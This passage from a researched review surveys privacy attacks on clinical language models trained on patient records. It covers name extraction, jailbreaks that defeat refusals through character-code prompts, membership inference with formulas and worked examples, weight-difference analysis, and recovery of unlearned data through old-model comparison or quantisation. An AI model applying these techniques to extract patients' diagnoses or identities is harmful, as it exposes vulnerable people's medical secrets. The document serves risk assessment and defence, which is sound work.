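The count rose in all four models with fewer than 4 billion weights and fell in the three larger ones. Without the untuned column, Gemma 3 12B would appear to be one of the models that leaked most, but it was better at naming people before it was fine-tuned on the records. Despite the fall, the larger models may have stored names but learned not to write them. The follow-up plans contained placeholders instead of names, and Szep and colleagues found that fine-tuning made a model write placeholders far more often.

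Furukawa and Oprea found the opposite effect of model size. They took medical questions from Reddit, added invented identities, and extended each question into a longer conversation in which the chatbot helped with tasks such as drafting an email to a doctor. They then fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on these conversations. An attacker who knew a person's name and a summary of their symptoms had five guesses at their email address. Fine-tuning changed the attacker's success rate by −0.6 percentage points for the 3-billion-weight model, +4.8 for the 7-billion-weight model and +13.8 for the 14-billion-weight model.

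The task probably explains the difference. The personal details in these conversations appeared in the chatbot's own replies, so training rewarded the model for producing them. Furukawa and Oprea also changed every weight, whereas the Munich team trained adapters. The Munich results for larger models are little reassurance for a clinic that wants a model to write letters or imitate conversations.

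An attacker often won't have the untuned model to compare with, but can correct for guesswork in another way. Furukawa and Oprea score each candidate answer C by

score(C) = ℓ(C | P_t) − ℓ(C | P_g)

where ℓ is the log-probability the model gives to C, P_t is a prompt about the target, and P_g is a generic prompt that mentions only the kind of detail sought. A large city is likely after either prompt, so the subtraction pushes it down the list. A small town that becomes likely only when the prompt mentions the target moves up. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some serving programs provide. The researchers still had to leave New York and Los Angeles out of their results, because the untuned model guessed those two cities for almost everyone.

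Even a comparison with the untuned model can make general learning look like memory, as with the Yale records. Also testing patients whose records were kept out of training addresses this problem. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, using a model trained on the coded diagnoses, drugs and test results of 228,508 hospital patients. They chose patients with depression, gave the model just enough of each record to identify the patient, and sampled 20 continuations. At the point in training with the lowest validation loss, the diagnosis appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for patients the model had never seen.

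On its own, the 16.4% would have looked like a leak. Stibbe and colleagues also gave each patient a random label, A or B, which the model could learn only by memorising it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model recovered the labels of training patients with a score of 0.549, so it had retained a little about individuals. A model they deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation. The main model had only 49.5 million weights and processed codes instead of prose, so its results may not apply to a language model trained on notes.

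### Prompts that get past a refusal

Developers often train chat models to refuse requests for private information. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around such a refusal. For *Security Breach Risk Assessment for Large-scale Language Models in Healthcare* (2025), researchers at Asan Medical Center in Seoul fine-tuned a model on the records of 26,434 patients from 2017 to 2021 and tested it with malicious questions. They report that rewriting prompts as character codes bypassed the model's safeguards up to 80.8% of the time. The chance that an answer exposed original training data was up to 21.8%.

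The 80.8% measures how often the safeguards failed, not how often patient data came out. The 21.8% comes closer to measuring leakage, but both figures are maximums, and the hospital's statement gives no rate for an untuned model or for patients outside the training data. The study shows that refusals are fragile more convincingly than it shows that a fifth of attacks recover a patient's details. In *Tailored Strategies for Applying Large Language Models in Clinical Settings*, its co-author Jun (2025) suggests strict limits on questions and answers when a task needs personal information, but considers leaving that information out of the training data the more fundamental protection.

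More forceful prompts do not necessarily recover more patient details. Szep and colleagues put the true prefix inside instructions that, for example, presented the request as data recovery. This raised the number of training names appearing anywhere in the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B's outputs from 1,604 to 46,186. They conclude that the plain attack underestimates memorisation, but the same instructions produced 45,637 matches from the untuned model. The prompt seems mainly to have made both models write more names, many of which matched somebody in a large collection. With the first letter supplied, the fine-tuned model completed fewer names correctly with the instructions (29) than with the plain prefix (91).

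Furukawa and Oprea got a similar result when they added eight public examples of people and their home cities to the prompt. The share of targets whose city appeared among 50 guesses fell from 15.7% to 5.0%. Public examples can show a model what form an answer should take, but they contain no information about a private patient.

### How much the attacker must already know

The true-prefix attack can look circular, since someone who has the text just before a name may well have the name too. MIT News reported a related point from MIT researchers, that an attacker who would first need the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests already has much of what the model could reveal.

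The objection is weaker for records with the names removed. A researcher or partner hospital may legitimately hold a redacted psychiatric note, and using the model to fill in the name would tell them whose note it is. Another plausible case is a colleague who saw part of a record on a screen.

Attackers can also extract details without the patient's record. Furukawa and Oprea varied what the attacker knew and allowed 50 guesses at a person's home city, using the model with 7 billion weights. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 11.1% to 15.7% when the attacker knew only the person's name, and from 8.0% to 22.6% when the attacker had the person's redacted conversation. For an attacker who knew only the name and the general format of the training data, the rate rose from 7.6% to 22.3%. Some of this gain may come from the model learning which cities were common in the data. The study had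 no comparison group of people left out of training, so this can't be ruled out. Fifty guesses is also a generous allowance. Dates of birth were much harder to recover, and even with the redacted conversation, the right date appeared among 50 guesses only 2.6% of the time.

Many people, including former staff, know the format of a hospital's notes. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) describes a variant for institutions that train a model together, in which a participant prompts the model with the words that precede personal details in its own records. The participant needs no text from the other institutions' patient records.

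The most realistic test so far is *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* by Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026). The team trained Qwen3.5-9B for three passes over 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients of small US family practices. They then tested what attackers with different knowledge of a patient could extract from the model. One attacker knew only public facts such as age, occupation and marital status. Another knew the details of the patient's latest appointment: name, date of birth, date of visit, doctor and practice location. A receptionist or a relative who saw a reminder could know all of these.

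When the prompt included the appointment details, 95.9% of the model's outputs contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's own notes. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 notes, so one appointment could produce text from several visits. But much of the copied text was standard wording. Ronaghi and colleagues classed 36% of the copied tokens as template text, and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes.

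Their test of sensitive diagnoses is more informative because it compares training patients with similar patients left out of training. The table gives the psychiatric results for training patients, counting only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Diagnosis | Public facts and name | Appointment details |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.57 | 0.58 |
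| Anxiety | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.59 | 0.78 |

With a name and public facts in the prompt, the model did hardly better on training patients than on others. With appointment details, it scored 0.223 higher on training patients, averaged over these four psychiatric diagnoses, HIV and abortion. The gap was 0.32 for HIV and 0.29 for abortion, which leaves an average of about 0.18 for the psychiatric diagnoses. Depression leaked least. When prompts included appointment details, the model was right every time it attributed bipolar disorder to a training patient, so an attacker could learn a real diagnosis. However, about half the patients in that test had the disorder, compared with 4.3% of those in the training data, so false alarms would matter more for an attacker who tried many names.

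Appointment details probably work so well as prompts because they appear at the top of each note, so the prompt matches the start of a text the model was trained on. They contain no clinical information, and an outsider can reconstruct them from a reminder email. Ronaghi and colleagues trained on whole notes with the names left in and chose patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, so their results are closer to a bad case than a typical one. They also tested the model before any chat training, and such training might have made it less likely to continue a note. A base model that someone had tampered with could leak more.

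None of these studies tested a model trained on counselling transcripts. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) studies a similar attack, in which the attacker tries to recover training dialogues without already having them, but it concerns chatbots for tasks such as finding a restaurant. Therapy transcripts could be easier to attack because patients talk about the people around them. A former husband, for example, may know the family history well enough to write a sentence much like one in the transcript, and he may be the person the patient least wants to read the rest. A clinic that tests its own model should therefore include prompts that a relative could write, for patients both inside and outside the training data.

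## Inferring whether a person's record was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a particular record, or something close to it, looks for signs that the record was in a model's training data. If a general hospital trained the model on all its patients' records, a positive result reveals little more than that the person was once treated there, but if an addiction clinic or psychosis service trained it on its own patients' records, the result discloses the person's condition.

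*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A blood test alone may not show that someone has cancer, but its presence in that model's training data does. A press release from the Technical University of Munich, *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), adds Knolle's hypothetical case of a recovered cancer patient whose insurer learns that their data was used to train a tumour model. The insurer charges a higher premium, and the patient never finds out why.

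The blood-test example applies only partly to psychiatry. Someone who holds a note from an addiction clinic can usually tell from the note who treated the patient, without the model. They learn something new from the attack when the record looks neutral, such as a family doctor's letter that the clinic copied into its training data. They can also learn something new when the record no longer contains the clinic's name or the diagnosis.

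### From a raw loss to a likelihood ratio

Researchers test these attacks by giving the attacker a mix of members (records from the training data) and non-members (similar records the model did not train on). The attacker computes a score for each record and guesses "member" if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

The simplest version is the loss attack. Training lowers a model's loss on its training records, so the attacker guesses "member" if

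−ℓ(x) > τ

where ℓ(x) is the model's loss on record x. This takes one query, provided the serving program returns token probabilities. The trouble is that some records are easy for any model to predict. A discharge note made of standard phrases can have a low loss even if the model never trained on it, while a rambling therapy transcript can have a high loss after training.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues tested the loss attack on a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, only 48% were. Among the 1% with the highest loss, none were. The attack could therefore identify some images as absent from the training data with confidence, but could not do the same for images that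 were present. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in most attacks on language models that do not correct for how predictable a text is.

An attacker can make that correction with a reference model, which did not train on the record. For a model that learned to give answer y to input x, the score becomes

score(x, y) = log P_target(y | x) − log P_ref(y | x)

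Standard phrases now score low because both models predict them well. The reference can be the public base model that the clinic fine-tuned. This requires no extra training but, as with the Yale records, a high score may then reflect the clinic's house style rather than memorization of the record. A reference model fine-tuned on similar records removes more of the effect of style, if the attacker can find such records.

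One reference model still doesn't show how much the loss on a record varies from one trained model to another. The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, known as LiRA, estimates this with shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains. Half of them train on the record and half do not. The attacker fits a bell curve to the scores from each half and compares how well the two curves explain the target model's score s:

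Λ(x) = p(s | μ_in, σ²_in) / p(s | μ_out, σ²_out)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores from shadow models trained with the record ("in") and without it ("out"). As the score, Carlini and colleagues use the model's confidence p in the correct answer, rescaled to log(p/(1 − p)), because the rescaled values follow a bell curve more closely than the loss does.

For an example using the loss itself, suppose shadow models trained without a transcript have an average loss of 2.40 on it, those trained with it average 2.10, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the clinic's model has a loss of 2.15 on the transcript, Λ is e³, or about 20, which favours membership. A loss attack that flagged every text below 2.0 would miss this transcript and flag any standard note with a loss of 1.2.

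Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their data sets. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes the need to train so many models as a limit on the attack's use. This may be less of a limit for small clinical models. Bandara and colleagues fine-tuned each model for their psychiatric phone app in 25 to 35 minutes, and at that pace 256 shadow models would take about five days on one machine. Finding enough similar transcripts to train them on would probably be harder.

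### Why the average score misleads

Many studies summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member (0.5 for guessing). Carlini and colleagues argue against such averages by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but if a clinic trained a model on 10,000 patients, the first attack would expose ten of them and the second would be practically useless.

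They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate, the share of members an attack detects, at a low false-positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly flags. When they used LiRA on a small GPT-2 model trained for 20 passes over Wikipedia text, the attack was right 65.6% of the time on average. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected only 1.4% of members, though random guessing would have detected 0.1%.

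Larger tests on language models have also given modest results. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied LiRA to GPT-2-type models with up to a billion weights. The attack succeeded, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Those models were trained from scratch on a huge collection of web text, whereas a clinic fine-tunes on far fewer records, so each record has more influence on the model.

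### Llemr and two medical question sets

*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test on a clinical language model. The model, Llemr, answers questions about a patient's laboratory tests, prescriptions and other hospital events. Its training data came from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified hospital records. The researchers ran the loss attack on the answers in 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the training data and 10,000 pairs from data the developers had held back.

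The average loss was 1.962 for members and 2.216 for non-members, but the two groups overlapped heavily, and the AUC was 0.539. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack detected 1.46% of members, correctly flagging 146 pairs and wrongly flagging 100.

Nemecek and colleagues also had ChatGPT reword the questions and answers, since a real attacker may not know the exact text. The result barely changed, with an AUC of 0.540 and a detection rate of 1.59%. This could mean that an attacker needs only the gist of a record, or that the training and held-back questions differed slightly in content, so part of the signal did not come from memorization. Attacks that used only each text's least predictable tokens did little better, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.55.

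These results are mildly reassuring, but the study did not test attacks that use a reference model or shadow models. It also scored each question-and-answer pair separately, whereas an attacker could combine the evidence from several pairs if a patient contributed more than one.

*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) reports far higher detection rates on some medical data. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of three models, each with about 3 billion weights, for two passes over the data. The data sets included MedInstruct, a collection of medical instructions and answers, and HealthCareMagic, which contains patients' questions and doctors' replies. Members and non-members came from the same source, and a classifier given only which words each text contained could not tell them apart.

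Their own attack relies on the fact that a model gains little from further training on a text it has already learned. In one test, a short extra round of training lowered the loss by 0.368 on average for new texts but only 0.125 for members. An attacker who can only send queries cannot train the model, but can put a helpful example C in front of the input and measure how much it improves the prediction:

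gain(C) = log P(y | C, x) − log P(y | x)

A small gain suggests that the model had already learned the answer. The attack tries several examples and keeps the largest gain. One version makes the examples by rewording the record's answer or masking some of its words. The table shows results for this version and two older attacks on Pythia-2.8B, one of the three models.

| Attack | MedInstruct: AUC | MedInstruct: detected at 1% false positives | HealthCareMagic: AUC | HealthCareMagic: detected at 1% false positives |
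|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 0.849 | 16.8% | 0.701 | 2.0% |
| Reference model fine-tuned on similar data | 0.891 | 41.4% | 0.799 | 1.0% |
| In-context probing | 0.882 | 27.0% | 0.853 | 12.2% |

An attack can have a high AUC, which is an average over all false-positive rates, and still fail when few false positives are allowed. The reference attack on HealthCareMagic had an AUC of 0.799, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it detected no more members than guessing would. All these rates are rough because each test used 500 members and 500 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 1% means only five false alarms.

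A stronger attack explains only part of the gap between 1.46% for Llemr and 41.4% for MedInstruct, because the plain loss attack already detected 16.8% of MedInstruct's members. The rest must come from the models, their training and the data. Llemr seems to have fitted its training data fairly loosely, since its loss on new data was about 1.13 times its loss on training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) found that attacks on image and purchase-record classifiers succeed more often when this ratio is large. It was 71 for the paper's most overfitted model and below 2 for models trained with standard precautions.

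The type of text also affects detection. Members were much harder to detect in HealthCareMagic than in MedInstruct, even though Lu and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times higher for HealthCareMagic, which should have encouraged memorisation. This may be because the doctors' replies vary more in how predictable they are, which makes attacks based on loss less reliable. Psychiatric conversations may vary in the same way, so the HealthCareMagic column is probably the better guide to them. In-context probing still detected 12.2% of HealthCareMagic members, and 17.2% when the target was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

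Many clinics train adapters instead of all the weights, which lowers the risk. In a separate test of adapters, the highest detection rate was 9.2%, at rank 64, using a version of in-context probing that takes its examples from public data. The same attack detected 2.8% when the base model was quantised to 4 bits during training. This doesn't show that quantising a model after training, as Bandara and colleagues did, would help as much.

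Hiding token probabilities from users gives limited protection. Lu and colleagues adapted their attack to use only the model's text, and its AUC for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on HealthCareMagic fell only from 0.942 to 0.914. They don't report this version's detection rate at a low false-positive rate.

### What a positive result tells the attacker

How much an attacker learns from a positive result also depends on how likely membership was beforehand. If π is the probability before the attack, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, the probability after a positive result is

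π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose an attacker has records from 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in a clinic's training data. An attack that detects 41.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate correctly flags about 41 people and wrongly flags 99. A flagged person therefore has about a 29% chance of being in the training data, compared with 1% before the attack. With the Llemr result, the chance rises only to 1.45%.

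| Result, at 1% false positives | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemr, loss attack (1.46% detected) | 1.45% | 14% | 59% |
| HealthCareMagic, in-context probing (12.2%) | 11% | 58% | 92% |
| MedInstruct, reference model (41.4%) | 29% | 82% | 98% |

The low starting probability fits a criminal who checks names from a large stolen database. Even the strongest attack in the table would be wrong about most of the people it flagged, but that may not deter a blackmailer, and people who never attended the clinic could also be harmed. The 50% column is closer to the situation of a former partner who already suspects that someone was in treatment. A positive result could make the former partner nearly certain, though the attack detects only a minority of patients.

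These calculations assume that the attacker can set the threshold to produce exactly 1% false positives. In practice, the attacker has to choose it using shadow models, and it may produce a different rate on the target. Jebreel and Sánchez tested this with image classifiers. They aimed for one false positive per 100,000 non-members but got an average of 33 when the target models were trained with precautions against overfitting. If 1% of the candidates were members, positive results were right about 67% of the time on average, though this varied widely between target models.

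The records flagged at such strict thresholds also changed considerably when the researchers repeated the training. A clinic therefore can't run one test, remove the patients it flags and assume the others are safe. Differential privacy instead limits how far any attack of this kind can succeed against any record.

### Which patients are most exposed

An overall detection rate can hide large differences between patients. Knolle and colleagues measured these differences in seven medical data sets, which included X-rays, mammograms, skin and eye images, heart tracings and emergency department records. For each data set they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that every patient's data was in about half of the models and absent from the rest. They then calculated how well a likelihood-ratio attack could separate the two groups of models for each record:

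AUC(x) = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the means and variances come from the models' rescaled confidence on record x. A patient's score is the highest score among their records, because detecting any one of them reveals that the patient's data was in the training set. Taking the highest of many estimates can raise a score slightly by chance, but sampling error is far too small to produce a score near 1 when the true value is near 0.5.

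Across all records, the attacks did little better than guessing. In every data set, however, they were highly successful, and in some cases almost perfect, for a small group of patients. The team had taken care to avoid overfitting, so poor training doesn't explain this.

Small groups were often overrepresented among the 1% of records most exposed to the attack. In the emergency department data, records from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared there 126% more often than expected from their share of the data. The excess was 31% for Black patients and 18% for patients with cancer. Among mammograms, the excess was 1,179% for images with findings suspicious for cancer, even though the models were trained to predict only breast density.

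By the same logic, a patient with an unusual diagnosis or background could be at higher risk in a psychiatric data set, but Knolle and colleagues did not test psychiatric data. A clinic can't identify its most exposed patients from rarity alone, because the correlation between group size and risk was only weak to moderate, and the medical image study by Parampottupadam and colleagues found that the rarest class was not the most memorised.

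Larger models exposed more patients. For skin images, the share of patients with a score of at least 0.95 rose from zero in the smallest model to 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 1,000, and finally 1 in 10. The last and largest jump came when the team doubled the width and height of the images given to the same type of model, so model size is not the only explanation. The team also used training settings chosen for a small model throughout, and these may have suited the larger models less well. The trend was similar but weaker for a much larger collection of chest X-rays.

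None of these results concern language models. Even the model for emergency department records predicted hospital admission from 64 measurements and other facts about a visit. Knolle and colleagues argue that their method would work on generative models with little modification, and Knolle plans to study such models in healthcare next, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* (2026). Knolle and colleagues measured only whether attackers could detect that a patient's data was in the training set, although Nature Asia's press summary, *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026), says that attackers can determine a patient's medical data from these attacks.

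Lu and colleagues offer a little evidence that the risk is unequal for language models. When they kept the learning rate constant, texts that came late in training were easier to detect, probably because fewer updates followed that could overwrite what the model had learned from them. A clinic that trained a model on its records from oldest to newest might therefore expose its most recent patients most.

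Georg Kaissis, a senior author on the *Nature* study, told TUM that an attacker needs access to the model, a data point to test, and computers running models based on the same type of data. Running the model locally restricts access to it only while its file stays on the clinic's own server.

Getting the data point is a bigger obstacle, since few people have a copy of someone else's therapy transcript. But a thief who stole records elsewhere might have suitable text, and incomplete information may be enough. In the emergency department data, some patients remained highly exposed to an attacker who knew only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

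Comparison models are the easiest of the three to obtain. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models using a third public model as the comparison. The attack required no training or specialised processor and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65, although the members and non-members came from different hospitals, which may have affected the scores. Someone attacking a fine-tuned language model can often download its base model to use as the comparison. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) studies membership inference against models fine-tuned with adapters.

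## What an attacker learns from a copy of the weights

Someone with a copy of a clinical model's weights can query the model without limits, logs or output filters. If the developers trained the model to refuse requests for private information, the attacker can train it to stop refusing.

An attacker with the weights can also test guesses about a secret without waiting for the model to generate it. If a brother's name has been redacted from a note, the attacker can compute the exact probability the model assigns to each of 10,000 first names in the gap, then repeat this with the public base model to see which names fine-tuning made more likely. This is harder to do through the hospital's own server, because the hospital might notice 10,000 queries about one patient and the server may not return probabilities for unlikely names.

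### Comparing a model with its public base

The form of the file affects how directly an attacker can compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. A separate adapter is the easiest case because multiplying its matrix B by its matrix A gives every change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix. An adapter is useless without its base model, so its description usually names the base, as *LoRA-Leak* points out.

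An attacker can recover these changes even after the adapter is merged into the base model. The attacker downloads the base model and subtracts its weights W from the merged weights W′, which gives BA apart from small rounding errors. The merged file may not include the base model's name, but the number and size of its layers leave few candidates.

Quantisation makes the subtraction much less precise. At 4 bits, each weight in a block can take only 16 values, so a small change from fine-tuning may disappear or look larger than it was. The attacker can still quantise the base model in the same way, run both models on the same text and compare their predictions. Bandara and colleagues' psychiatric app relies on fine-tuned models at 4 bits, which suggests that quantisation preserves much of what a model learns in fine-tuning.

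### What the base model adds to membership inference

*LoRA-Leak* measured how much comparing a fine-tuned model with its public base helps an attacker tell whether a text was in the training data. The attacker has both models but knows nothing about the training data or settings. The researchers used adapters to fine-tune three models, the largest of them Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, on news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions. They made three passes over 8,000 to 10,000 texts. They then ran fifteen attacks on 512 texts from each collection that had been used in training and 512 that had not.

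The strongest attack on Llama 2 concentrates on the tokens in a text that the model found hardest to predict. For each token xₜ, it computes

z = (log P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) − μₜ) / σₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of all tokens the model could have written at that point. A high z means that the token was likely compared with its alternatives, even if its own probability was low. The attack averages z over the least predictable tokens. To use the base model as a reference, the attacker compares this average with the base model's average for the same text. The table shows the AUC for this attack and the plain loss attack on Llama 2.

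| Training data | Loss attack | Loss attack with base model | Unlikely tokens | Unlikely tokens with base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.648 | 0.705 | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.530 | 0.583 | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.600 | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.775 |

Using the base model improved both attacks on all three collections. On news articles, the base model was also a better reference for the strongest attack than models the researchers had trained for that purpose.

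An attacker could run these attacks without the weights if a hospital server returned the probability of every possible token. Gradients, which only someone with the weights can compute, added little against Llama 2. On the medical questions, the two gradient-based attacks had AUCs of 0.600 and 0.624 without the base model, compared with 0.600 for the plain loss and 0.689 for the attack that uses unlikely tokens. A copy of the weights helps mainly because it guarantees the attacker complete probabilities and nobody can cut off the queries.

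The study used exam questions rather than patient records, and it reports only AUCs, which don't show how many people an attacker could identify with few false alarms. But the training was fairly cautious, with only three passes over the data. After ten passes, the best AUCs for Llama 2 came close to 1.

The choice of matrices made a large difference. The researchers compared adapters in different parts of Llama 2, keeping the number of trained weights roughly constant. On news articles, the best AUC was 0.765 with adapters on all the large matrices, 0.755 with adapters on only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and 0.601 on only the attention matrices. Savine's comparison covered only the attention matrices, so it may have missed the part of the model that leaks most.

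### Working backwards from the weights

Membership inference requires a candidate text. An attacker without one might try to reconstruct the training records from the changes in the weights. Researchers have reconstructed training images from some image models by gradually adjusting a guessed image until it fits the weights. Text is harder to reconstruct because it consists of separate tokens, which an attacker can't adjust gradually.

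Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, therefore searched existing texts for ones that would have changed the base model in a similar way. If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and θ_f for the fine-tuned weights, a text x scores highly when

step(x) · (θ_f − θ₀)

is large, where step(x) is the change that training on x would make. The method builds up a set of texts whose combined steps point in the direction the weights actually moved.

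The researchers tested the method on a model that sorts news articles into four topics. They selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages, labelled them with the fine-tuned model and trained a new model on them. The new model reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% when trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% when trained on the real data. But the selected passages were little closer in meaning to the original articles than random passages were. Their distance from the originals was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages and about 0.69 for a sample of the real articles.

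An attacker who tried this on a psychiatric model might end up with public forum posts about depression that would train a similar model, but would not have any patient's transcript. The method can find a real record only if that record is already in the collection being searched. Morris and colleagues mixed the true training texts into the collection and conclude that an attacker may be able to locate them there. For a thief with a large stolen database, this would be another kind of membership inference.

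In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) recovered the subject of the training data by comparing a fine-tuned model with its original. They ran both models on the same web texts, which were unrelated to the training data, and compared their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference over 10,000 texts and translated the result into related words. They also amplified the average difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model was writing. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking started writing about cakes when they asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

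Minder and colleagues gave these clues to an AI agent that could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the broad subject of the training data for 91% of 33 test models. Without the clues, an agent did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the clues was less successful at identifying details, and its descriptions scored at least four out of five for only 30% of the models.

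These models had learned from unusually uniform data. The traces were weaker after more realistic specialised training and almost absent after general chat training, and mixing in unrelated text removed most of them. The method is poorly suited to finding an individual record because it detects what the training texts have in common. If a model is advertised as psychiatric, its subject is already known. The risk is greater if a hospital trains a model on an addiction clinic's records and releases it under a neutral name, since the attacker would then learn that a patient's presence in the training data reveals a diagnosis.

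### Old versions and removed patients

When a patient withdraws consent, a clinic can retrain the model from its base without that patient's records. The new model has learned nothing from them, but anyone who kept the old model can compare the two. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, combine the models' predictions for each next token:

log q = log p_new + w(log p_old − log p_new)

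Here p_old and p_new are the two models' probabilities, and w sets how strongly to exaggerate the difference between them. The attacker picks the token with the highest q, excluding tokens that are extremely unlikely under the old model.

Suppose that at some point in a note, the old model gives "medication" a probability of 0.4 and "lithium" 0.2, while the new model gives them 0.5 and 0.02. The old model alone would write "medication". With w = 2, q is proportional to p_old²/p_new, which is 0.32 for "medication" and 2 for "lithium". The attacker's program therefore writes "lithium", which lost most of its probability when the clinic removed the patient.

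Wu and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 synthetic medical notes, each about a different invented patient, and removed 100 of them. The attacker knew details such as the patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. Using the new model alone, the attacker could not exactly reproduce the rest of the note for any of the removed patients. Using the old model alone, the attacker could do so for 14% of them, and using both models, for 21%.

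Most of the exposure therefore came from the old file itself, and the comparison added seven patients in every hundred. The team trained on the notes for eleven passes, which favours memorisation, but the comparison also helped after lighter training. With a small model trained for three passes on news articles, it raised exact recovery from 10.1% to 22.4%, although the attacker already had the first half of each passage.

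The defences tested did little. Adding unrelated text to the retraining data, up to ten times as much as had been removed, reduced recovery only slightly. Adding random noise during retraining removed most of the benefit of comparing the old and new models, but only at levels that badly damaged the new model. An attacker who saved the old model's token probabilities for the patient may not need the old file.

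Comparing the old and new models might also reveal who asked to be removed, because the new model should predict that person's records noticeably worse. Wu and colleagues did not test this, since their attacker already had part of each removed record.

### What quantisation removes and what it restores

In tests on three small models, the rounding in quantisation erased only some memorised text. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) used passages the models were known to reproduce word for word, gave each model 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 32. At 8 bits, the models still reproduced at least 97% of the passages they could reproduce at full precision. At 4 bits, in a common format called NF4, the share was 39% for a model with 160 million weights, 27% for one with 410 million and 72% for one with a billion. The largest model lost only about 4% of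 its general ability to predict text.

Sasi concludes that larger models retain more memorised text. The evidence is weak, because only three models were tested and the middle-sized one retained the least. The passages also came from the models' original training, not from fine-tuning. Still, a model that retains 72% of its memorised passages is not safe to share.

The evidence is mixed on how much quantising the base model during fine-tuning reduces membership inference. *LoRA-Leak* reports that the best AUC on medical questions fell only from 0.775 to 0.773 at 8 bits and 0.751 at 4 bits. Lu and colleagues saw a much larger drop in the share of members detected at a low false-positive rate. Quantised training may therefore protect better against confident identification than the AUCs suggest, but neither study used patient records.

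Quantisation can also bring back data that a clinic thought it had removed. Because retraining is expensive, developers often use approximate unlearning, which adjusts an existing model to suppress particular content. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantisation to 4 bits.

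The reason is that these methods change the weights very little. In simple quantisation, as *QUAIL* (2026) explains, the gap between neighbouring permitted values is

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N

where w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest weights and N is the number of bits. If the weights run from −0.08 to 0.08, the gap is 0.01 at 4 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0325. Both values round to 0.03, so quantisation cancels the change. At 8 bits the gap is 0.000625, and the two values stay distinct.

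*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) found a similar effect with adapters. After one unlearning method, a model correctly answered 2.8% of questions about people it was supposed to have forgotten, but this rose to 26.2% when the researchers simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter. The effect did not appear when they merged the adapter and quantised the whole model to NF4, which is closer to how the psychiatric app works. The paper also describes 8-bit quantisation as harmless, but the evidence for this is doubtful because the simulated 8-bit rounding may have broken the models. The 8-bit scores were zero even for models that had barely forgotten anything and still answered more than half the questions at 4 bits.

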